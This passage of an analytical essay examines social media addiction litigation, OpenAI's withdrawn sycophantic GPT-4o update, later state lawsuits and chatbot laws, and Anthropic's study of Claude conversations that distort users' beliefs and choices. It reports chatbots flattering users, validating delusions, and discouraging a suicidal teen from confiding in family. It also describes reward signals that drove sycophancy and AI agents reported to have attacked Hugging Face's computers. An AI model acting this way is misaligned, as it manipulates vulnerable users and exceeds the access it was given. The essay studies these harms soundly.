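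The cases that followed in the same litigation ended without verdicts. A Florida teenager settled with YouTube, TikTok and Snap, then dropped his claim against Meta days before the trial, according to Constantin's *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case* (2026). The first school district chosen for trial settled with all the companies. Jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, which had two teenage plaintiffs, began in late October. Meta had settled with both by 30 October, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). Snap had also settled with both by 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026).

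Two larger awards against Meta, both in New Mexico, concern other harms. In March a jury ordered it to pay $375 million in a case about child predators and misleading claims of safety. In October a judge set a $25 billion penalty for deceiving Facebook users about their privacy, which Meta says it will appeal (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*).

A verdict about one woman is weak evidence about the typical user, and settlements are weaker evidence because companies settle for many reasons. But the trials show how slowly this harm became visible. Fourteen years passed between YouTube's switch to watch time and the first verdict that treated a product's hold on a child as a defect, and during those years the companies counted the same behaviour as a success in their metrics.

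The largest product changes came from a settlement between Meta and nearly every state, announced in August. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms, which still needed court approval. Meta would hide like counts from users under 18, remove cosmetic surgery filters, and silence notifications at night and during school. It would also limit under-18s to two hours a day and block their access from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifted the restrictions.

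Most of these terms deal with features that people had already identified as harmful, so a company could comply and look for other ways to hold teenagers' attention. But under the time limit, a teenager who goes from four hours a day to two gets roughly half as much of whatever the app does to her, including any effects that nobody has named. This could make the limit a joint improvement if the harm depends on time and she doesn't spend the other two hours on another app. The settlement partly addresses switching to other apps, since the limit drops to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours if rival platforms accept similar terms. Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026) reports that $5 billion of the payment depends on rivals. A limit that covers every platform also comes closer to what the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study wanted, because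 no teenager has to log off alone.

But the harm may not depend mainly on time. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had surveyed Instagram users about their bad experiences, compared the limit to allowing two hours of cigarettes a day. He also told Newsday (2026) that the agreement "allows Meta to define harm". An independent auditor will assess whether the new features work, but if Béjar is right, it may check only for harms that Meta has agreed to count.

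## ChatGPT and companion apps: what complaints, lawsuits and laws changed

Public pressure took years to change how Facebook ranked posts, but in April 2025 ChatGPT's users got OpenAI to withdraw a new version of its chatbot in about three days. OpenAI explained the mistake in May. In November, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) described much of what had happened inside the company, based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

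### How the flattering version won

The update was to GPT-4o, the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions, trying changes such as new ways of using feedback from users, a better memory and fresher data. The company kept the handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then gave these to some of its users in an A/B test. Users preferred the answers from one version, which staff came to call HH. According to four employees, users were also more likely to come back to it each day.

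In early 2023, OpenAI began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, recalls that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered. Two years later, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

OpenAI then gave HH to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what the company calls a vibe check. The team thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway, and all users had it by 25 April.

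The two accounts differ on how clearly the team had identified the problem. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. If OpenAI's account is complete, its testers sensed a problem but couldn't name it. If the employees are right, the testers had named the harm and the company trusted its metrics instead. That would be closer to Berenstain's reading of the Carmita Wood case, in which the people in charge had already heard the complaint.

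Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

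### Why the ratings missed it and the public didn't

OpenAI blames several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's release tests were unlikely to catch this because none measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

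The new reward signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, probably did more to create the flattery than the A/B test, which failed to stop it. Training can use a vast number of these ratings. Using an A/B test to choose the best of, say, eight candidates provides only as much information as three yes-or-no answers, and OpenAI had made just five major updates to GPT-4o in a year.

The people who ridiculed HH after its release may have been different from those who liked it in the test. Suppose 55% of testers slightly prefer HH to the old version and 2% hate it, so HH wins the test. Among 100 million users, 2% is two million people, and if one in a thousand of them posts a screenshot, the company faces 2,000 embarrassing screenshots. Public complaints give far more weight to strong feelings than an A/B test does, because the test counts someone who hates HH the same as someone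 who slightly prefers it.

Another explanation is that users could compare answers after the release. A woman whose chatbot calls her business plan brilliant may have no reason to doubt the compliment until she sees that the chatbot also praised the soggy cereal cafe. People in an A/B test see only their own conversations, so they can't compare experiences as the women at Cornell did. Both explanations suggest that the public will catch flattery that looks silly in a screenshot but miss flattery that seems reasonable in each conversation.

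Average ratings can also hide a rare but serious harm. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose the company gave 100,000 people a new version that doubled that rate, while another 100,000 kept the old one. About 140 people in the first group would show such signs, compared with 70 in the second. Even if all 70 extra people gave the new version a thumbs down, its approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

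A company that counted signs of psychosis would easily find the difference, because chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 30. Even if its detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in a thousand, the counts would be about 240 and 170, a gap still too big to attribute to chance. But OpenAI wasn't counting these signs, and its investigators, who searched for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, did not yet search for self-harm or psychological distress.

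### The version that came back

Complaints led OpenAI to withdraw HH, the most flattering version, and return hundreds of millions of people to GG, a version from late March. GG was milder, but it was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding.

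This is leftover harm, since the complaints didn't make GG any worse than it had been in March. But it may have been more serious than the harm people complained about. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some people were affected for weeks or months, while HH, the version the public ridiculed, was available for only a few days. Adam Raine, a California teenager, talked to ChatGPT about suicide, and it discouraged him from telling his family. He died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out. HH therefore can't explain all of these cases, though nobody can say how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway.

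One of the first signs of trouble had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received a flood of emails from people who said they were having incredible conversations with ChatGPT and that it understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These people would presumably have given the chatbot a thumbs up, so a company that waited for complaints would not have heard from them.

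Sycophancy was already a known harm. A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic, a rival AI company, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. In 2020, OpenAI's staff had examined Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology, and found that some users seemed to depend on their chatbots to cope with depression. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, says that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release. The episode is therefore good evidence that companies neglect harms they don't measure, but weaker evidence about harms nobody has thought of.

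### Emotional reliance becomes a number

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and to let problems with a model's personality block a release. It also promised to act on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B tests looked good. This could help with harms that nobody can describe yet, because OpenAI would give more weight to an expert's sense that something is off. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps these promises, since they never see the versions it blocks.

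Lawsuits soon added to the pressure. Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. That month OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. In September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason before answering. OpenAI updated GPT-5 in October, and the estimates below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

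| | Psychosis or mania | Suicidal planning or intent | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, since August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Acceptable replies in automated tests, August version | 27% | 77% | 50% |
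| Acceptable replies in automated tests, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them is about 1.2 million people. The rows on replies to people with signs of psychosis also cover other mental health problems.

OpenAI defines emotional reliance as attachment to the chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It had studied the subject before the HH release, including with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but had not used that research to decide which versions to release. In October it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

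OpenAI's response is important evidence against the idea that public pressure only displaces harm. A controversy over ChatGPT's silly compliments, followed by lawsuits over suicides, led the company to track emotional reliance, a harm that many of the people affected may enjoy. Its researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but the controversy seems to have helped make it part of the release process.

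OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* suggests how much difference such pressure can make. In August, GPT-5 scored 0.273 out of 1 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance. Seven weeks later, those scores had risen to 0.926 and 0.976. Its August scores in ten other categories, including threats, extremism and personal data, ranged from 0.653 to 0.933. Nine of these also rose, and extremism fell by less than 0.01.

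The model did worst in the two categories OpenAI had just added, and it then improved most in those. Part of the gap may come from the tests, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations. If the rest is real, a harm can stay large mainly because nobody counts it, and then fall within weeks once somebody does. The scores show no sign of displacement, but they could only show it among harms OpenAI had already listed.

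Clinicians found smaller improvements than the automated tests measured. For emotional reliance, undesired replies fell by 94% in the automated tests, from 50% to 3%, but by only 42% in the clinicians' ratings. For mental health, the reductions were 89% in the automated tests and 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The gap was much smaller for suicide, a long-standing part of OpenAI's tests, with reductions of 61% and 52%.

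The comparison is rough because clinicians judged GPT-5 against GPT-4o on one set of conversations, while the automated tests compared two versions of GPT-5 on another. Clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Still, OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its progress, so the model may have learned to meet the guides' criteria better than it learned to satisfy clinicians.

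### Complaints about the safer model

Some users disliked GPT-5 because it flattered them less. They found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could relax its restrictions on ChatGPT. Users could now choose a personality for their chatbot, such as "friendly" or "quirky", and the company planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

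That month Turley also declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

In the model with one visible and one unnamed harm, complaints push against the visible harm. Here, people complained because the company had removed something that may have been harming them. A user with an unhealthy attachment to a chatbot has a strong reason to object when it changes, so a company that only tried to reduce complaints might have brought the old version back.

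The 5% target shows that OpenAI still wanted growth after it had closed off some ways of getting it, which is the condition under which the theory predicts displacement. It doesn't show that OpenAI did anything harmful to reach the target. The company says it wants "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them, and a chatbot that gives better answers should bring more people back.

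### Whether subtle flattery fell too

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that GPT-5 reduced both sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance. OpenAI's technical report for the model gives its main version a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a fall of nearly two-thirds. The GPT-4o score dates from months after HH was gone, so at least some of the milder flattery seems to have fallen too. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, the model behind many of the incidents in Florida's lawsuit, in February 2026, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

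These results suggest joint improvement, but a sycophancy score is most reliable when the user is plainly wrong. Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding. A chatbot could avoid flattering him and still put his reasons first, describe his sister's only briefly and suggest that he give her time to come round. No single sentence would be sycophantic, but he would come away thinking he has little to apologise for.

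PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* describes a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations from November 2025. The analysis found that the chatbot told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio alone doesn't show that ChatGPT agrees too readily, because people ask many questions to which the right answer is yes. A better test would present the same dilemma in two conversations, asking in one whether to leave a job and in the other whether to stay. If the chatbot says yes both times, it is agreeing with the way the question is worded.

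Outside testers found that GPT-5 still had trouble with harms that build up slowly. Common Sense Media, which rates media for families, and psychiatrists from a Stanford lab found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But Nina Vasan, who directs the lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 couldn't pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at MIT also found large improvements, except in how GPT-5 responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

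OpenAI has since worked on risks that become clear only over time, using summaries that help the model take earlier warning signs into account. The work covers self-harm and harm to others, but not emotional reliance, which also builds up over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. The safeguard therefore doesn't hurt the company's popularity, but a company guided by user ratings alone would have had no reason to build it.

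One of OpenAI's examples shows how hard it can be to tell care from an attempt to keep a user talking. To illustrate its improved model, the company published the model's reply to a user who likes talking to AI more than to real people. The chatbot says that he deserves connection with others too, then asks why talking to it feels easier. A good therapist might ask the same question, but it also invites another message. The reply would do well both on a test of emotional reliance and on a metric that counts further messages, so a company that used both would have little reason to prefer a reply that let the conversation end.

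To find out whether harm moved into subtler forms, someone would have to compare versions of ChatGPT from before and after April 2025 on tactics that OpenAI doesn't test for. One such tactic is ending an answer with an offer to do more, which is easy to count both in ChatGPT and in a chatbot from a company that hadn't faced a controversy.

### What the states accuse OpenAI of

State governments acted on the complaints in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed the company on behalf of a coalition of 42 states. The subpoena covered ChatGPT's sycophancy and how the company keeps users engaged, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Eight more states sued separately on 14 October, and Texas sued on 23 October.

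Most of the harms in the October suits are visible. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the eight complaints mainly concern physical harm and behavior that can lead to it, such as encouraging suicide, violence or delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. The complaints also cover children's data, bad tax advice and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers.

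But some of the claims concern harms that users may not notice. The eight states mention damage to critical thinking and argue that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to build dependency. Florida alleges that the company failed to warn users about cognitive decline and behavioural addiction, according to State AG Report's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas says ChatGPT is addictive to children, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. Legal pressure therefore now extends beyond harms that victims have reported. If a court penalised OpenAI for causing dependency or lost skills, the company would have a reason to reduce them even if its users were content.

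Less visible harms will be harder to prove. A family can show a court the messages a teenager exchanged with ChatGPT before he died. But someone whose reasoning has got slightly worse over two years probably has no record of how well she reasoned before, and age, a new job or poor sleep might also explain the decline.

Florida also says the flattery was deliberate. According to ArcaMax, the state claims OpenAI engineered the chatbot to agree with people because longer conversations produce more data and more paid subscriptions. The story of HH suggests a less deliberate process. Engineers gave too much weight to answers that users liked, and managers released the version that won the test.

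The eight states rely mainly on consumer protection laws, which forbid a company from selling a dangerous product and lying about it. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the cases may therefore depend on whether OpenAI told the truth about ChatGPT. If so, OpenAI could easily comply with part of the law by warning that heavy use may weaken critical thinking, which would make its marketing more honest without protecting anyone's critical thinking. The states are also asking the courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works, which could do more to protect users.

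Politics may have influenced some of the suits. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding the Texas attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. This is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

In a lawsuit over a different matter, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of running experimental AI agents without adequate safeguards. In July 2026, hundreds of these agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

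### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks. It adds that no system can be perfect and that any new rules should apply to the whole industry. The last point is reasonable, because if only one company makes its chatbot less clingy, users who miss the old behaviour can switch to a competitor. Turley's memo suggests OpenAI felt this pressure.

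OpenAI will probably argue in court that ChatGPT's answers are speech, which the US Constitution protects. Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play characters, made a similar argument after a mother in Florida sued it over her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that early stage of the case.

OpenAI is also likely to argue that the people who came to harm were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. This argument is harder to answer, because if 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in their conversations, some will die by suicide even if the chatbot always responds as well as anyone could. A list of tragic cases therefore can't show how many deaths ChatGPT caused. OpenAI's A/B tests might help. If users given one version had more crises than users given another, earlier troubles would be unlikely to explain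 the difference.

OpenAI can also point to the safeguards it has added. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the states' allegations may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media tested the teenage version in October and found that some protections didn't work as intended. If the safeguards work, they help OpenAI's case, but they are also evidence that the earlier complaints and lawsuits did some good.

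### What the new laws cover

Lawsuits take years, and in the meantime some governments have written rules for chatbots.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | In force since November 2025 | Requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services; users must get regular notices that they are not talking to a human |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Requires safeguards against content about suicide and self-harm, and break reminders for known minors; companies must report crisis referrals each year from July 2027 |
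| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force since February 2025 | Bans certain manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm |
| US Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Opened in September 2025 | Orders seven companies to explain how they test for harm and make money from engagement |

The two state laws deal mostly with suicide and with people mistaking a chatbot for a human. New York requires companion chatbots to display a notice that they aren't human when a conversation starts and at least every three hours after that. A man who talks to one for two hours every evening spends 730 hours a year with it and never gets the three-hour reminder. He sees the notice at the start, but he probably already knew he was talking to a chatbot. The people De Freitas and colleagues kept in conversation by appealing to their curiosity presumably knew this too.

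An early draft of California's SB 243 would have required companies to stop companion chatbots from encouraging people to use the product more or rewarding them at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. Legislators removed this requirement before they passed the bill. The final law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but they first have to know they were injured.

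The yearly reports may not reveal much either. Companies will have to report how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress, that the company had become better at noticing them, or that the chatbot had started giving crisis numbers to users who mentioned only a bad day. Companies will not have to report how long people spend with their chatbots, or whether those people see less of their friends.

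The Federal Trade Commission goes further by asking companies how they measure harm before and after a release, and how they profit from engagement. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes this as an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children, so the answers may not reveal much about adults. The inquiry is also a study, so the commission can't use it to impose fines, but it can use what it learns in later cases.

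Character.AI has changed its product more drastically than any of these measures require. In November 2025, after several families had sued it, the company stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, though adults still can. In January 2026 it agreed to settle several of the families' cases, and Kentucky sued it the same month. Like Meta's time limit for teenagers, the ban could reduce harms that nobody has identified, as long as the teenagers don't move to other apps.

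The EU's ban comes closest to covering harms that users don't notice. It applies to techniques "beyond a person's consciousness" and to deceptive or purposefully manipulative ones. A technique is banned only if it distorts people's behaviour enough to lead them into a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Companies that break the rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

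The law applies even if no one complains, and it covers techniques that distort people's behaviour whether or not they were intended to. According to the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, a system could learn manipulative techniques from training on human feedback without anyone intending it, which is roughly what Williams and colleagues found in their experiments. The harm must be significant, but the Act's introductory text allows for harm that accumulates over time, so a little extra conversation every evening might count. To prove such a case, a regulator would need to know what users would have done without the technique, and the companies that run A/B tests are in the best position to find out.

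## Chat logs: how users rate conversations that may harm them

Regulators rarely see the records that would show how a chatbot affects its users, because the companies keep them private. In January 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published an analysis of some of its own records, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The analysis covers 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025, and more than 500,000 older conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. If users give good ratings to conversations that harm them, a company that trains its chatbot on ratings may end up with more conversations of that kind.

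### Beliefs, values and actions

The team looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, or to make judgements and take actions that don't reflect their own values. The team calls this disempowerment potential and divides it into three kinds.

The first is reality distortion potential, where the chatbot's answers could give someone a false picture of the world. A woman thinks her neighbour is spying on her through her television because it clicks and flickers, and the chatbot tells her these are telltale signs. The second is value judgement distortion potential, where the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong. A man describes a quarrel with his girlfriend and asks who was at fault, and the chatbot calls her toxic and says he deserves better. The third is action distortion potential, where the user hands over a decision or an act that ought to express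 their own values. Someone who is dating asks the chatbot to write every text message, sends them unchanged, and waits three or four hours between replies because the chatbot said so.

Each conversation got a grade from "none" to "severe" on each kind. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the December sample:

| Kind of potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
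| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The most common kind of severe potential for harm appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

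A conversation can have the potential to harm someone without actually harming them. The researchers point out that doctors have this potential too, because patients depend on them both for treatment and for an understanding of their own health. The girlfriend in the example may have behaved badly, and neither Claude nor the researchers heard her side. Users had usually asked for what they got, with questions such as "am I wrong?" The definition also excludes some things that other people might count as harms, such as losing a skill that the person doesn't need to see the world accurately or live by their values.

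### How the team classified conversations without reading them

A small Claude model first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code, which left about 110,000, or 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each one using long written instructions with examples. It also wrote short descriptions of what the chatbot and the user had done. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group. The researchers worked from the counts and the group summaries.

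To check Opus's grades, a person graded 50 conversations that users had submitted with a rating. The grades covered the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot. Opus gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level on everything except the severe cases. In a separate check, the first step threw out about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have graded moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues say their rates are not precise estimates, which seems right.

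### What the ratings showed

Users gave a thumbs up to 79.8% of the conversations they rated. For each of the three kinds of harm, that share was higher among conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm.

The team also searched for signs that the potential had turned into something real, which it calls actualised disempowerment. Here the ratings split.

| Group of conversations | What put a conversation in the group | Ratings |
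|---|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential | What the chatbot said and how far the user went along with it | Above average |
| User adopted a false belief | The user acted on the belief, declared herself convinced, or regretted having believed it | Above average |
| User took over the chatbot's values | The user adopted a value and later regretted or disowned it | Well below average |
| User acted on the chatbot's words | The user did something because of the chatbot and regretted it, or saw that it wasn't her own judgement | Well below average |

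Some people in the second group had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most of them still believed what Claude had confirmed. People in the last group had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, and a typical comment was "I should have listened to my own intuition."

In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations (about 480 per million) showed a user adopting a false belief, and 0.018% (about 180 per million) showed a user taking the kind of action users regretted. A company that searched its badly rated conversations for problems would have a fair chance of finding some of the regretted actions, but it would probably miss most of the false beliefs.

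Users gave lower ratings to conversations with the harm they recognised and higher ratings to those with the harm they didn't. This is close to the evidence needed to support the claim about hidden harms. The second harm was not entirely unnamed, because Anthropic's researchers could describe it well enough to write instructions for finding it. But the people affected couldn't describe it, and their ratings would have misled the company.

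### How much the definitions guarantee

The contrast is partly circular. A conversation could be in either of the two low-rated groups only if the user expressed regret or something like it, and people who regret what a chatbot made them do tend to give it a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues give the same explanation for the low ratings.

The same problem affects the false-belief group in the other direction. For example, a user thanking the chatbot for opening her eyes could put a conversation in that group, and someone who says that is likely to give a thumbs up.

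The grading instructions for reality distortion affect the main result to some extent. They define a severe case as one where the user rarely or never pushes back, and they treat a user who keeps questioning the chatbot as evidence that nothing is wrong. Conversations with dissatisfied users were therefore less likely to get a high grade. This can't fully explain the result, because most people who ask for a recipe or a spreadsheet formula don't argue with the answer either, and their conversations are also included in the average.

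Timing may have slightly raised the ratings of conversations with disempowerment potential. The comparison pools all the months, but the share of thumbs up rose from 76% in October 2024 to 84% a year later, and disempowerment potential also became more common. If conversations after May 2025 were twice as likely to have moderate or severe potential, this alone would put the ratings of conversations with such potential almost one percentage point above the average.

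The result also mostly concerns moderate cases. In the December sample, moderate action distortion potential was about 50 times as common as severe. A moderate case might involve someone who regularly asks what to do about problems at work and follows the advice. Users may rate such conversations highly because the advice was good.

When a company trains on ratings, the effect depends on whether the same user would have rated a different answer lower. The logs can't show this, because each user saw only one answer. An experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) comes closer. In it, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to continue with. They clearly preferred the sycophantic chatbot, which 54.6% chose, compared with the third expected by chance.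 Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so they may have known roughly what they were choosing.

### Whether a preference model favours disempowering answers

Ratings usually affect a chatbot through a preference model, so Sharma and colleagues tested one. They had Claude invent 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a bad answer, such as a plea to be told what to do. They ran these through a small model instructed to validate everything and kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without those instructions, then wrote 32 answers to each, and another Claude model marked which were disempowering.

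The preference model scored the answers, and the team looked at which one scored highest as the number of answers grew. If each answer to some message has a 50% chance of being disempowering, an indifferent preference model will pick a disempowering one half the time, however many answers there are. With four answers, a model that always avoids disempowering ones will pick one only when all four are disempowering, which happens one time in 16, while a model that always prefers them will pick one 15 times in 16. The team simulated both extremes and compared them with a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

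The standard preference model behaved much like the indifferent one. Choosing answers by its scores did not change the rate of disempowering answers much, even with 32 to choose from. This is evidence against a strong selection effect, at least at Anthropic. If training on preferences steadily pushed chatbots towards harms that users like, the rate should have risen. The disempowering answers look more like leftover harm that the preference model did little to remove.

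Other evidence on preferences points to a weak effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. It also cites a study of four such collections in which the preferred answers were slightly more sycophantic.

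But the test is weaker evidence about companies that train on raw user reactions. Anthropic included honesty and harmlessness in its preference model's training, whereas the reward signal that OpenAI added before its April 2025 update, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, measured only whether users liked an answer. Picking the best of 32 answers also applies much weaker pressure than reinforcement learning, which uses the scores repeatedly, so a slight preference that the test can't detect could add up during training.

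Some of the answers marked as disempowering were also arguably fine. In one of the invented conversations, a user has a report due at five, hasn't eaten by one o'clock and begs the chatbot to decide for him. One answer tells him to stop, eat something and then work for 45 minutes. Another gives nearly the same advice but ends by asking what sounds more doable. The grader marked the first as disempowering, but the preference model scored it 0.84 and the second −0.14. Most people would probably prefer the first answer too. The grader also sometimes gave different marks to answers with no apparent difference, and random errors like that would hide a modest preference in either direction.

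### The rise during 2025

Among the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time. Anthropic also reports that sycophantic behaviour declined from one generation of Claude to the next over the same period. On the surface, this looks like displacement, as if reducing a well-known fault had increased a less familiar one.

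There are several reasons for doubt. The rise was gradual, while a new model should have caused a jump. Much of what the team measured was also an extreme form of sycophancy rather than a replacement for it, since sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude distorted people's beliefs. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), which rated various companies' models for flattery and agreement, found no substantial trend towards more of either.

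The users may have changed instead. They talked more about personal subjects, but the potential for harm also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the change in subjects can't explain the whole increase. People may have become more willing to tell a chatbot about their troubles. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations involved a moderately vulnerable user, such as someone in acute distress.

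Better models could also have produced some of the rise, because people with fewer complaints would rate fewer conversations. Suppose that out of 1,000 rated conversations, 200 concern code that didn't work and 40 others have disempowerment potential. If the number of code failures halves and nothing else changes, the share with disempowerment potential rises from 4% to 4.4%. This explanation works less well for the rise within personal subjects, such as divorce, because those conversations rarely involve code.

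In another test of whether users like disempowering conversations, Sharma and colleagues compared each subject's monthly share of the ratings with its monthly rate of disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and −0.92 for software development. These figures add little evidence, because any two measures that rise over the same 14 months will be correlated, and software's correlation is negative because its share fell while disempowerment potential rose.

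None of this meets the standard for displacement. The grades don't depend on ratings, but the only conversations old enough to show a trend were ones that users chose to rate. The team also had no similar chatbot under less pressure to compare with Claude. It published its instructions so that other companies could run the same analysis on their own logs, but none appears to have published results.

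### What ChatGPT's users didn't mention

The nearest equivalent for another chatbot uses older and more public data. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, took 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures the user gave no overt sign of it, and in only 12% was the failure plainly visible. (The rest were mixed.)

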